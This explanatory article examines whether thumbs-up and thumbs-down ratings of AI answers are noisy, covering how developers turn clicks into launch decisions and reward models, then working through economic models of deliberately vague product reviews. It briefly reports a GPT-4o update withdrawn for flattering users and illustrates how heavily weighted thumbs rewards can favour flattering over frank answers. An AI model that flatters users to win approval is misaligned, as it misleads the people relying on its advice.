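# Is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on AI answers noisy by design? What the economics of reviews implies

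## What happens to a thumbs-up, and in what sense could it be noisy?

Thumbs feedback is the one-click rating, up or down, that a user can give a single answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The buttons sit below the answer, and most people ignore them. Developers use the clicks to see how a product is doing, to help decide whether a new version is ready for release, and sometimes to train that version.

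Customer reviews in online shops do a similar job to ratings of chatbot answers, and economists have worked out in some detail what such reviews can and cannot convey. One economic model implies that reviewers who want to help later buyers will blur some of their reviews on purpose. Whether the same holds for people who rate chatbot answers depends on what happens to their clicks and on what "noisy" means, since economists and engineers use the word for different things.

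### What the developer receives

Suppose a user asks an assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and clicks thumbs-up when the answer fixes it. The developer now has the question, the answer and one of two values, and usually much more. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rated answer, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may use it for research, for studying user behaviour and for training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (August 2026 version), specially trained teams review the feedback and attached chats. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years and uses it to develop its products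 and machine-learning technologies.

At all three companies, then, a click can bring into training a conversation that the user's settings would otherwise have kept out. One exception is Gemini Notebook, a research tool, where Google neither reviews nor trains on Workspace customers' thumbs ratings, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*. The policies mostly permit training on a click rather than require it, so a developer could just count the click instead.

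Users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a large Chinese assistant, or about one in 600 sessions. In the same sample, they flagged 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question, which can also signal dissatisfaction. They point out that clicking does almost nothing for the user's task and brings little immediate benefit.

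### From a count to a launch decision

The simplest use of a thumbs-up is as a product statistic. The developer adds the click to thousands of others and tracks the share of thumbs-up over time, perhaps separately for coding questions or for users in one country. A sudden drop after a release suggests that something has broken. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company trains and reviews ChatGPT updates, mentions user feedback among the signals that staff watched in the days after a release.

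Clicks can also count before a release, in an A/B test, where the developer randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the current one, then compares the two groups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically gets 10% of the traffic, and the comparison covers one week. Meta judges the outcome by how much people use the product. OpenAI looks at thumbs feedback, usage patterns and users' choices between two answers shown side by side. In such a test, the spreadsheet click is one vote for whichever version wrote the answer.

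Besides the vote, OpenAI uses automated evaluations and safety checks to decide whether to launch a new model, and has experienced staff talk to the model and report whether anything seems wrong. These sources can disagree. In April 2025, some testers found a GPT-4o update slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the test results were good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

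### From a click to a reward

Through training, a click can also affect the model's future answers. OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then runs reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", which OpenAI says are based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal from thumbs data. This account describes GPT-4o, and OpenAI may train its newer models differently.

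Models learn to do quite literally what they are rewarded for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that favoured mentions of goblins. The company removed the signal to stop goblins from appearing in answers where they were irrelevant.

A click cannot serve as the score directly, because during training the model writes answers that no user will ever see. The developer therefore trains a reward model to predict how well an answer would be rated, and uses its score to help train the assistant. OpenAI does not describe how it turned clicks into a reward signal, but Nie and colleagues describe how Meta built a thumbs-up predictor. It takes in the conversation and the answer and produces a number u, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts into a probability between 0 and 1 that the user will react with a thumbs-up. During training, the penalty for each prediction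 is −ln p if the user gave a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) if not. A prediction of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 when the thumbs-up arrives and 1.61 when it doesn't. Training adjusts the predictor to lower the total penalty over many examples, which makes its predictions more accurate.

In this set-up, "no thumbs-up" covers both users who disliked the answer and users who liked it but moved on without clicking. The predictor estimates the chance of a click, which depends on how good the answer was and on how inclined people are to click at that point in a conversation. Nie and colleagues judged the score unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, so they use it to help select training examples. Language models write several answers to the same prompt, and the scores help to rank them. If the best answer clears a set threshold, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate. Their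 main score comes from comparisons by trained annotators, whose work they can control more closely.

A reward model can also stand in for users in testing. Hong and colleagues trained one on user feedback and tested it on 2,000 answers, half with positive and half with negative feedback. It classified 77.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They then collected 4,900 conversations in which the original answer had drawn negative feedback and had 26 language models write new answers. The reward model classified 57.1% of the answers from the highest-ranked model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as satisfactory. No user rated any of the new answers, and the reward model had misclassified more than one in five of the test answers, so it is only a rough substitute for user feedback.

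How much a thumbs signal matters in training depends on its weight relative to other signals. Take two answers to someone who wants an opinion on a business plan, one flattering and one frank, and suppose for simplicity that the total reward is a weighted sum of two scores, predicted thumbs and accuracy. The flattering answer gets 0.9 for thumbs and 0.6 for accuracy, and the frank one gets 0.6 and 0.7. If thumbs carry a tenth of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.69 to 0.63. If the same clicks carry half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training will produce more answers like it.

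Later users never see the spreadsheet user's click. They only meet the assistant that came out of the launch decision or the training run.

### Noise, bias and coarseness

Engineers who call user feedback noisy usually mean that it contains errors. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model on what users do after an answer, such as whether they keep the model's edits. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data. Nie and colleagues likewise call user signals "inherently noisy" even after extensive filtering, and they also describe several biases. Three things should be distinguished here because they need different remedies.

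Noise, in the strict sense, is random error in a rating. For example, a user who liked the spreadsheet answer taps the wrong button on a phone. Suppose one click in ten is wrong in this way, whether or not the user liked the answer. An answer that 80% of raters liked will then show about 74% thumbs-up, and one that 60% liked will show about 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better answer still leads, and a developer who knows the error rate can calculate the true figures. More data reduces the effect of chance, which typically moves each figure by four or five points with 100 clicks per answer and by about half a point with 10,000.

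Bias is systematic error in one direction. If the frank opinion of the business plan served its readers better but the flattering one got more thumbs-up, the ratings are biased towards flattery. Ten thousand more clicks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Correcting the bias requires another source of information, such as a check on whether the advice was sound.

Coarseness is detail lost because different experiences get the same rating. One user may get a spreadsheet answer that saves an afternoon of work while another gets one that is only adequate, and both may click thumbs-up. A developer can correctly read either click as "good enough or better", but can't tell from it which answer the user got. Any two-button scale loses this detail, whatever its users intend. Collecting more clicks may recover some of it if users have different standards for a thumbs-up,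 because more of them will then approve of the excellent answer than of the adequate one. More clicks won't help if everyone has the same standard.

### What the review model claims

In the economic model, reviews are noisy because reviewers are deliberately vague about some experiences. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2024) considers a reviewer who cares about later buyers. This reviewer sometimes wants the next buyer to try a product even when that buyer can expect to lose slightly from it, because one more purchase produces information for everyone afterwards. The reviewer's best rule is to report very good and very bad experiences exactly and to send one vague message for all the moderate ones, which leaves consumers as a group better off.

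Economists call this pooling, which means sending the same message after different experiences, so that readers cannot tell them apart. Nobody in the model presses the wrong button, so there is no random error for the usual engineering tools to average away. Readers also know how reviewers behave and allow for it when they read a vague review, so they do not overrate the product on average, and there is no slant for those tools to subtract.

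Thumbs feedback raises two separate questions. The first is whether concern for future users makes people's ratings uninformative, which depends on what raters know and want. "Uninformative" is stronger than the review model supports, since a reviewer who follows the best rule still reports extreme experiences in full. The second is whether a developer should merge the moderate ratings, either by offering users fewer options or by discarding detail after they click. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a developer might gain by merging the ratings of people who never thought about later users and might lose by merging the ratings of people who did.

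## Why would a reviewer who wants to help others blur a review?

Only people who have bought a product can review it, so when an honest but lukewarm review puts someone off buying, everyone loses the review that person would have written. A reviewer who wants to help later buyers therefore has to weigh telling them everything against keeping new reviews coming. Smirnov and Starkov base their case for vague reviews on this conflict in a 2025 paper in the *European Economic Review*.

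### What buyers know and what they want

In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. A good product is worth H to a buyer on average, and a bad one is worth L. The price c lies between the two, so a good product is worth buying and a bad one is not. The paper's example sets H = 3, L = 0 and c = 1, so values are expressed as multiples of the price.

In the example, individual experiences, written x, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around these averages, with a standard deviation of 4. A single experience is therefore weak evidence of whether a product is good. A good product gives its buyer an experience with negative value 23% of the time, and a bad product gives an experience worth more than its price 40% of the time.

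Buyers arrive one after another, and each reads all the earlier reviews before deciding. The public belief, p, is the probability that the product is good, as judged by someone who has read those reviews. Someone who buys at public belief p can expect to gain pH + (1 − p)L − c, which is 3p − 1 in the example. Setting this to zero gives the buying threshold, the public belief at which the next buyer is exactly indifferent:

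threshold = (c − L)/(H − L) = 1/3.

A buyer who has used the product knows more than the public does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the public belief and the experience into a private belief, b:

b = p·f(x|H) / [p·f(x|H) + (1 − p)·f(x|L)],

where f(x|H) is how likely the experience x is with a good product and f(x|L) how likely it is with a bad one. Suppose the public belief is 1/2 and the first buyer has a poor experience, worth −2.5. A bad product is about twice as likely as a good one to produce that, and the buyer's private belief falls to 0.32, just under the threshold.

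People in the model consider only their own expected gain when they buy, but when they review, they want later buyers to do as well as possible. By then they have already paid for and used the product, so nothing they write can affect their own payoff. The main version of the model also assumes that reviewers commit to a rule for reviewing before they have the experience, and that readers know the rule. Reviewers who choose their words after the experience, or who can only tell the truth or stay silent, face further constraints.

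The most important assumption is that information comes only from purchases. In the classic models of social learning, by contrast, each person receives a private hint about the right choice whether or not they act on it, and others see only what that person chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that learning in such models would be efficient if people passed on their hints in full, but their choices reveal too little. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, show that where such learning is inefficient, a planner who controls what people see and pays them for their choices cannot make it efficient on a finite budget.

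With reviews, by contrast, people can pass on everything they learned, but doing so may prevent the next piece of information from being produced. Bénabou and Vellodi (2025), who independently developed a very similar model in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, note that the conflict depends on this link. If later people received and shared their own information whatever their predecessors did, nobody would have a reason to hold anything back.

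### Why it takes a third buyer

With only two buyers, there is no conflict. The first buyer reviews the product and wants the second to make the choice that is best for the second, so the full truth is the most helpful review. Bénabou and Vellodi also say that the conflict needs at least three people.

Now suppose there is a third buyer, and the first buyer's private belief is 0.32. If the first buyer reports this honestly, the second expects to lose 0.04 by buying (3 × 0.32 − 1 = −0.04), and so doesn't buy or leave a review. The third buyer then has the same information as the second and doesn't buy either. Both get zero, as would any later buyer.

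If the second did buy, the third could use what the second found out. An experience worth more than about 1.8 would lift the belief above 1/3, and the third would then buy. The chance of such an experience is 62% if the product is good and 32% if it is bad. Buying gains the third 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so the third's expected payoff is

0.32 × 0.62 × 2 − 0.68 × 0.32 × 1 ≈ 0.17.

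This is the value of experimentation, meaning what later buyers gain from the information produced by one more purchase. It is at least four times the second buyer's expected loss of 0.04. The first reviewer cares about both the second buyer and later buyers, and so wants the second buyer to go ahead. But the second buyer doesn't want to lose money for a stranger's benefit, and won't buy if the review tells the truth.

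So the reviewer would like the second buyer to be slightly too optimistic. If the reviewer could make readers believe 1/3 when the truth is 0.32, the second would buy, and the third would inherit the same excess optimism. The third would then buy after any second experience above 1.5, when the right cut-off is 1.8. The second experience has about a 3% chance of falling between those figures, and a third buyer who makes that mistake loses 0.02 on average. The false belief therefore lowers the third buyer's expected payoff by about 0.0006, compared with a gain of 0.17. Bénabou and Vellodi call this a trade-off between experimentation and accuracy, and near the threshold the gain from experimentation far exceeds the loss from inaccuracy.

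Further below the threshold it evens out. The second buyer's expected loss grows, and the third is less likely to discover that the product was good after all. If readers hold a belief of 1/3 and the reviewer's private belief is b, the second and third buyers together can expect

(3b − 1) + (1.65b − 0.35) = 4.65b − 1.35,

where the first bracket is the second buyer's payoff and the other is the third's. The total is positive when b exceeds about 0.291. Below that, even a reviewer who could mislead readers at will would rather tell them that the product is probably bad and let the purchases stop.

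Bénabou and Vellodi say the model also describes one person over time. Someone who knows they are too cautious when deciding might benefit from forgetting some mildly bad experiences, so they stay willing to try again.

### Why the message has to cover some better experiences too

Suppose reviewers sent the message "borderline" whenever their private belief was between 0.291 and 1/3. Readers, who know the rule, would work out that the average belief behind the message was about 0.31, so the exaggeration wouldn't persuade them to buy.

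A vague message can still persuade the second buyer if reviewers also send it after experiences that leave their private belief a little above 1/3. A buyer who sees "borderline" then knows only that the reviewer's belief lies in a range, and if it averages 1/3 across that range, buying is just acceptable. The buyer's belief is correct given the message, but they may still buy when the reviewer's actual experience would have put them off.

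Commitment matters here because a reviewer whose private belief is 0.36 would rather reveal it. The second buyer would still buy, and the third would get more accurate information. Keeping to the vague message helps only because it lends credibility to reviewers whose experiences were slightly worse.

### Why a little vagueness always pays

The example might owe its result to convenient numbers, but Smirnov and Starkov have an argument that doesn't depend on them. Start from a rule of complete honesty and change it slightly, so that reviewers send one vague message whenever their private belief is within a small distance e of the threshold. (The upper edge may need a small adjustment to keep the average at the threshold.)

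The gain from the change is proportional to e. Reviews in the lower half of the range used to stop a purchase and now allow it, and the share of reviews in that half is proportional to its width. At the threshold, the second buyer loses nothing by purchasing and the third gains about 0.195, so each additional purchase adds roughly that much.

Purchases further below the threshold are worth less than 0.195, because the second buyer loses more and the third gains less. The average shortfall and the share of reviews it applies to are each proportional to e, so the loss is proportional to e². In the upper half of the range, the second buyer would have bought anyway, and the only loss comes from the third buyer's slightly inaccurate belief. That loss is even smaller, proportional to e³, because the chance of a mistake, the size of the mistake and the share of reviews are each proportional to e.

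When e is small, e² is much smaller than e. With the example's values and a public belief of 1/2 before the first review, the gain comes to roughly 0.30e and the main cost to roughly 3.6e²:

| Distance e from the threshold | Gain from rescued purchases | Cost of including worse prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.0060 | 0.0014 |
| 0.04 | 0.0120 | 0.0057 |

Doubling the width doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. The gain exceeds the loss by the most at around e = 0.04, and beyond about 0.08 the vague message does more harm than good. Other values of H, L and c would change these figures, but the gain would always be larger for a small enough e. Complete honesty is therefore never the best rule in this model, as long as one more purchase has some informational value at the threshold.

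The argument needs experiences that can bring the private belief arbitrarily close to the threshold. If only two experiences are possible, "it worked" and "it broke", the resulting beliefs may both be far from the threshold, leaving none near it to pool. Bénabou and Vellodi likewise note that their pattern of reporting only the extremes requires at least three possible experiences.

### What happens when there is no last buyer

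Three buyers are enough to show the conflict, but real products have many more. In the three-buyer case, the second reviewer tells the truth because the third buyer is the last. If there is a fourth buyer, the second reviewer also has a reason to be vague, and how vague depends on what the first review said. The first reviewer then has to consider how a review will affect both the next purchase and the next review.

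Smirnov and Starkov solve this for an endless sequence of buyers. They prove (Theorem 1) that the best rule keeps the same shape, with exact reports at both extremes and one vague message for a single range between them. That message leaves readers exactly at the buying threshold, so the next person buys.

The main idea of the eleven-step proof is fairly simple. Let V(r) be the total expected payoff of all future buyers when the public belief is r, with later payoffs discounted slightly so that the infinite sum stays finite. Below the threshold, V is zero because nobody buys, so no reviews arrive and the belief never changes. At the threshold, V jumps to a positive number because the next buyer, who expects only to break even, may discover that the product is good, and everyone afterwards can benefit.

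The shape of V determines where detail is useful. Above the range of vague reviews, V curves upwards, so splitting one belief into a higher and a lower one raises the average payoff, and precise reports are better than vague ones. Below the threshold, V is flat, so describing a terrible experience exactly has the same effect on everyone as writing "don't buy". Only the jump in V gives a reviewer a reason to be vague, and since there is one jump, one vague message is enough.

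The vague message covers an unbroken range around the threshold because the experiences closest to the threshold are the best ones to blur. Each experience below the threshold lowers the average belief behind the message, and each one above raises it. In the example, the average has to be at least 1/3, or the next buyer won't buy. Among the bad experiences, those just below the threshold lower the average least, and the purchases gained by including them are worth most. Among the good experiences, those just above the threshold are the least harmful to blur. Raising the average by a given amount takes more of them, but the harm from blurring an experience grows with the square of its distance from the threshold, so several small distortions do less harm than one large one.

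The same reasoning explains why the average is exactly at the threshold. If it were any higher, reviewers could report the best experiences precisely instead of including them in the vague message. The next person would still buy after either message, and later buyers would know more.

V depends on how future reviewers behave, and the best behaviour for reviewers depends on V. To solve for both, one can start with any guess for V, find the best reviewing rule for that guess, calculate the V that this rule would produce, and repeat. Because later payoffs count for less, each round shrinks the error in the guess, and the process settles on a single answer.

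Bénabou and Vellodi independently analysed the version with commitment, using different mathematical tools, and also found a single middle range of vague reviews, with an average belief exactly at the threshold. They report that their results agree with Smirnov and Starkov's for three buyers. The result for an endless sequence of buyers rests on Smirnov and Starkov's proof alone.

### How much the vagueness is worth

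Theorem 1 shows that some vagueness is best, but not whether it makes much difference. The calculation below uses the model's formulas and the example's values, but is not from the paper.

Suppose there are three buyers and the public belief is 1/2 before the first review. The first buyer's expected payoff is 0.5 under any reviewing rule. If reviews are completely honest, the second buyer's expected payoff is 0.549 and the third's is 0.589, for a total of 1.138 between them. The third does better because there is usually a second review to read.

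The best rule pools private beliefs from about 0.29 to 0.37. These correspond to experiences worth between −3.2 and −1.3, and about 12% of first reviews fall in that range. The lower edge is just above 0.291, the belief at which a purchase stops being worthwhile, because adding each bad experience to the message also requires blurring some good ones.

Compared with complete honesty, the third buyer gains 0.0094 and the second loses 0.0035, so the total for all buyers rises by 0.0059, or about half a percent.

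The gain is small because the vague message changes the second buyer's decision in only about 6% of cases. Each of those purchases is worth about 0.10 on average to the two buyers together. If every review were published in full and someone could order the second buyer to purchase whenever that helped the two of them overall, the total would rise by 0.0061. The best reviewing rule achieves nearly all of that gain, so the vagueness itself wastes very little.

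If ten people, instead of one, decide after reading the second buyer's review, and none of them learns from the others, the best rule pools private beliefs from about 0.24 to 0.41. That range covers roughly a quarter of first reviews, and the gain rises to about 2%. Adding more readers widens the range, but only up to a point. Even if the second buyer's loss were negligible next to the interests of a huge audience, a reviewer with a private belief below about 0.21 would not want readers to believe 1/3, because too many of them would buy a bad product.

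In this example, later buyers lose very little if an honest reviewer doesn't know the optimal rule. The theorem gives reviewers a reason to be somewhat vague, but that reason is fairly weak when few people depend on the next purchase.

### What counts as a moderate experience

In the theorem, an experience is "moderate" if it leaves the belief close to the next buyer's tipping point. Which experiences do that depends on what people believed beforehand, so the vague reviews aren't necessarily the three-star ones.

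In the calculation above, the vague message covered experiences worth between −3.2 and −1.3. The average experience with a bad product is worth 0, so every experience in that range is worse than average even for a bad product. An experience worth 1.5, halfway between the averages for bad and good products, leaves the belief at 1/2, which is far from the threshold, and the best rule reports it precisely.

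The range moves a long way when the starting belief changes. The same calculation for three different starting points gives:

| Public belief before the first review | Experiences that get the vague message | Share of first reviews | Gain for second and third buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 19% | 2.2% |
| 1/2 | −3.2 to −1.3 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | −10.6 to −8.9 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

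The vague reviews describe middling experiences only in the top row, where the first buyer was already undecided. When people think a product is 80% likely to be good, the next buyer would hesitate only after a disaster worth about minus ten times the price. A reviewer following the best rule would be vague about that disaster but exact about a disappointing purchase, since disappointment would not stop anyone from buying.

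The range of experiences that reviewers blur also shifts as reviews come in. A run of good reviews moves it down towards experiences that almost nobody has, so reviewers then report nearly everything in full. Vagueness is most common, and most useful, for products whose next buyer is already close to deciding not to buy.

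## What if reviewers cannot commit to a rule, or can only stay silent?

The best rule sometimes requires a reviewer to be vague about an experience they would rather describe exactly. Real reviewers haven't promised to follow such a rule, so someone who has just used the product can write whatever seems most helpful at that moment, and readers know it.

The outcome depends on whether reviewers can lie. If they can write anything they like, economists call their reviews cheap talk, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as communication in which nobody's preferences depend directly on the message. A positive review is as easy to write as a negative one, and either matters only through what readers do next. If reviewers can stay silent but cannot lie, economists call it verifiable disclosure. The same conflict over the next purchase arises in both cases, but it makes different reviews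 less precise.

### Cheap talk: one vague recommendation makes the rest vague

When reviewers cannot commit to a rule, economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern in which no reviewer would do better by sending a different message and readers correctly understand what each message means. In the earlier three-buyer example (H = 3, L = 0, c = 1), the buying threshold is 1/3 and the public belief before the first review is 1/2.

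Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here. Another purchase is worthwhile only if the first buyer's private belief is at least 0.291. If readers believed every review, first buyers with private beliefs between 0.291 and 1/3 would all claim 1/3 to secure the second purchase, and readers would soon stop believing that claim.

As under commitment, the weakest recommendation therefore also has to cover some better experiences, up to a private belief of about 0.37. Under the best rule, every reviewer whose belief is above 0.37 reports it exactly.

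Without commitment, reviewers can't credibly report their exact beliefs. Suppose one could credibly report a belief of exactly 0.38. A reviewer whose own belief is 0.36 would rather send that message than the weakest recommendation, which conveys an average belief of 1/3, because 0.38 is closer to 0.36 and the second buyer will purchase either way. Reviewers near the top of the weakest recommendation's range would therefore stop sending it, the average belief behind it would fall below 1/3, and it would no longer persuade anyone to buy.

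To stop this, the two messages must differ enough in meaning that a reviewer on the boundary between them is indifferent about which to send. At a private belief of 0.37, the third buyer's expected payoff is 0.263 if readers share that belief and 0.258 if they believe 1/3. The payoff also falls if readers are too optimistic, reaching 0.258 again when they believe about 0.41. So the next recommendation must lead readers to believe about 0.41.

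If a message means 0.41 and its range starts at 0.37, the range must end at about 0.45. By the same reasoning, the next recommendation means about 0.50, and so on up the scale. Smirnov and Starkov derive the condition that links each message to the next, and these figures come from applying it to the example. If the weakest recommendation means exactly 1/3, the top message's range usually won't have the required average, so in most equilibria the weakest recommendation means slightly more than 1/3.

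Bénabou and Vellodi prove in the online appendix to *(Pro)-Social Learning and Selective Disclosure* that reviewers can use only finitely many different messages above the threshold. Below it, precision makes no difference, since nobody buys.

### The conflict is local but the vagueness is not

The chain is related to a classic result from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). When an informed adviser's interests differ from the decision-maker's, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The advice becomes more informative as their preferences get closer.

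In the textbook version, the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the adviser always wants the decision to be slightly higher than the listener would choose. If the difference is 0.05, the adviser can use at most three messages, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. If the difference is 0.01, the adviser can use up to seven. The listener can believe an exact number from the adviser only when there is no difference.

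That adviser wants to exaggerate whatever the truth is. In the review model, only reviewers with private beliefs between 0.291 and 1/3 want to exaggerate, and they account for about 6% of first reviews in the example. A reviewer with a private belief of 0.6 wants readers to believe exactly 0.6, and readers would like to know it. The reviewer still can't communicate it, because each precise message would tempt reviewers with slightly lower beliefs to send it too, starting with the few who want to exaggerate. Bénabou and Vellodi call this a ripple effect.

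With cheap talk, reviewers are vague about even the best experiences, so readers learn from a rave review only that the experience was somewhere in the top range.

### Vagueness can now do harm

Cheap talk usually has several equilibria, and nothing in the model guarantees a good one. There is always what Sobel calls a babbling equilibrium, in which reviewers write the same things whatever happened to them and readers ignore the reviews, so neither side can improve matters alone.

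The example also has an equilibrium with two messages, "buy" and "don't buy", which is the model's nearest equivalent to a two-button scale. Reviewers switch between them at a private belief of 0.316, so a few still recommend a product that they think the next buyer should avoid. They exaggerate less than they would with a finer scale, because "buy" leaves readers with a belief of 0.55, which is so far above 0.316 that the third buyer would make more mistakes.

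A third equilibrium has "don't buy" and four grades of "buy". The table compares each equilibrium's combined expected payoff for the second and third buyers with their payoff under complete honesty. These are calculations for the example, not results from either paper.

| How the first buyer reviews | Private beliefs at which the message changes | Combined payoff | Difference from complete honesty |
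|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | None | 1.049 | −7.8% |
| "Don't buy" or "buy" | 0.316 | 1.119 | −1.6% |
| "Don't buy" or four grades of "buy" | 0.29, 0.39, 0.50, 0.62 | 1.142 | +0.4% |
| Best rule with commitment | Vague from 0.29 to 0.37, exact elsewhere | 1.143 | +0.5% |
| Complete honesty (not an equilibrium) | Exact everywhere | 1.138 | – |

With four grades of "buy", reviewers get most of the benefit that commitment would bring. The weakest grade leads to some worthwhile purchases that would otherwise be missed, and the loss of detail in the higher grades does little harm. With only one grade, the lost detail does more harm than the extra purchases do good. So the argument that some vagueness always helps fails without commitment. It shows that a small amount in the right place is better than none, but under cheap talk nobody chooses the amount or the place.

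### What "inevitably noisy" means

Smirnov and Starkov conclude that reviews are "inevitably noisy" whether or not reviewers can commit. For cheap talk, their Proposition 1 and Theorem 2 rule out full honesty as an equilibrium unless no later review could change anyone's decision.

Economists call such a situation a cascade, in which everybody from then on does the same thing, whatever the next person experiences. An example is an established product that people would still buy after its worst possible failure. Its reviewers have no purchase to save, so they lose nothing by telling the truth. In an endless version of the running example, the exception never applies to a product people are still buying, because the bell curve allows experiences terrible enough to overturn any belief. It does apply to the second of three buyers, whose review is the last one anybody reads.

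So "inevitably" means that, outside a cascade, readers can never recover every experience exactly from the reviews. The result sets no minimum on how much they miss, and with four grades of "buy" they miss rather little. "Coarse" would be a better word than "noisy", because what they miss is detail.

The result is weaker for an endless sequence of buyers than for three. Smirnov and Starkov rule out full honesty but say they only partly describe what happens instead. In particular, they don't show that reviewers always divide experiences into unbroken ranges.

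With more than three buyers, the second reviewer also has reasons to be vague. A slightly better first review might then make the next one much less informative, and a reviewer may no longer want readers to believe something close to the truth.

### Telling the truth or saying nothing

Most people who dislike a product stay silent rather than write that they liked it. Bénabou and Vellodi take this as their main case and assume that a buyer can either report an experience truthfully or leave no review.

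They argue that online reviews are closer to this than to cheap talk. Platforms label verified purchases and remove fakes, reviewers post photos and specific facts, and experiments have found that many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the assumption to papers by Grossman and Milgrom from 1981. In laboratory tests of communication games, Frechette (2017) found that senders gave more information when it was verifiable, and that receivers responded more to it.

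In Bénabou and Vellodi's model, some buyers can leave a review at no cost and others find it too much trouble, whatever their experience was. A missing review might therefore come from someone who had nothing to hide. The model has three buyers, and the first has three options to weigh up:

- If the private belief is at or above the threshold, the first buyer reports the experience. The second will purchase anyway, and both later buyers are better informed.
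- If it is slightly below, the first buyer stays silent, so that the second still purchases and has a chance to discover that the product is good.
- If it is far below, the first buyer reports the experience and the purchases stop.

So reviewers withhold only mildly bad experiences. Suppose 90% of buyers can review in the usual example, where the starting belief is 1/2. The first buyer then withholds experiences worth between about −2.8 and −2.2, which leave that buyer with a private belief between 0.307 and 1/3.

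Silence is mildly bad news. In this case it lowers the public belief from 0.50 to 0.45, and the second buyer still buys. Readers in the model automatically lower their belief when they see no review. Someone who looked only at the published reviews would overrate the product, so the published reviews are biased upwards. The other two settings don't produce that bias in a reader who takes each message at its average meaning.

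### Two limits on useful silence

A reviewer can't hide just anything this way. Bénabou and Vellodi identify two constraints, and whichever is stricter determines how much reviewers withhold.

The belief constraint is that readers must still be willing to buy after seeing no review. If every buyer were able to leave one, silence could only mean an experience bad enough to be worth hiding. Readers' belief would then fall below 1/3 and they would stop buying, so staying silent would achieve nothing. Silence can work because some people never review, so readers can't be sure that a missing review means a bad experience. This uncertainty helps least when the public belief is already close to the threshold, because even a small drop would end the purchases.

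This is related to the well-known "unraveling" argument about sellers who can prove their quality. The seller with the best goods will prove it, so buyers infer that silent sellers have something worse. The next-best seller then wants to prove quality too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Sellers always want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible, but a helpful reviewer whose private belief is just below the threshold wants readers to hold the lowest belief at which they would still buy.

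That difference leads to the incentive constraint that the reviewer must prefer silence to telling the truth. The reviewer can't choose what readers will conclude from silence. In the case above, a reviewer with a private belief of 0.31 who stayed silent would leave readers believing 0.45, so the third buyer would be too optimistic. If the public belief starts at 0.8, silence leaves it near 0.8. The third buyer would then purchase after almost anything the second might report, so another purchase has little value as an experiment and the reviewer might as well tell the truth.

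Withholding is therefore most common when the public belief starts at an intermediate level. With 90% of buyers able to review, the first buyer withholds private beliefs as low as 0.308 if the public belief starts at 0.34, 0.297 if it starts at 0.36, and 0.307 if it starts at 0.50. If it starts at 0.80, the buyer withholds only private beliefs between 0.3326 and 0.3333.

Bénabou and Vellodi prove that it vanishes only as the starting belief approaches the threshold or certainty. Their 2024 working paper had made the stronger claim that silence would not encourage any purchases over a range of high starting beliefs.

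With commitment, by contrast, the vague range remains at every starting belief. Bénabou and Vellodi point out that reviewers could carry out the best rule without lying, by staying silent wherever it calls for the vague message. But the rule also requires silence from some people with slightly better experiences, who would rather report them once they have had them. Without commitment, even honest reviewers cannot promise to withhold that good news.

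The appendix also relaxes the assumption that all buyers have the same threshold. If some buyers need the product more than others, and know it, any bad news stops someone from buying. Reviewers then stay silent about experiences that are only slightly worse than expected, even if the product still looks worth buying for most people. The silent reviewers are the mildly disappointed ones, which is closer to what people usually mean by having a moderate experience.

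### Why easier reviewing can backfire

Many platforms try to get more reviews by making them less trouble to write, or by paying for them. In the model, this raises the share of buyers who are able to review. Bénabou and Vellodi prove (Theorem 3) that the range of withheld experiences first widens and then narrows as that share rises. For the example, with a starting belief of 1/2, their formulas give:

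| Share of buyers able to review | Private beliefs the first buyer withholds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.331 to 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.322 to 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.307 to 0.333 |
| 99% | 0.292 to 0.333 |
| 99.9% | 0.318 to 0.333 |

When few people can review, the second buyer probably won't report anything either, so encouraging that purchase yields little information. The third buyer will likely keep any false optimism the silence created. As reviewing gets easier, a second purchase becomes more informative, which gives the first buyer more reason to stay silent about a mildly bad experience, so a subsidy for reviewing can reduce disclosure.

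Buyers can become less forthcoming about bad experiences without leaving fewer reviews overall. In the example, raising the share of able reviewers from 50% to 90% makes the first buyer less forthcoming, but the chance that this buyer leaves a review still rises from 49% to 87%.

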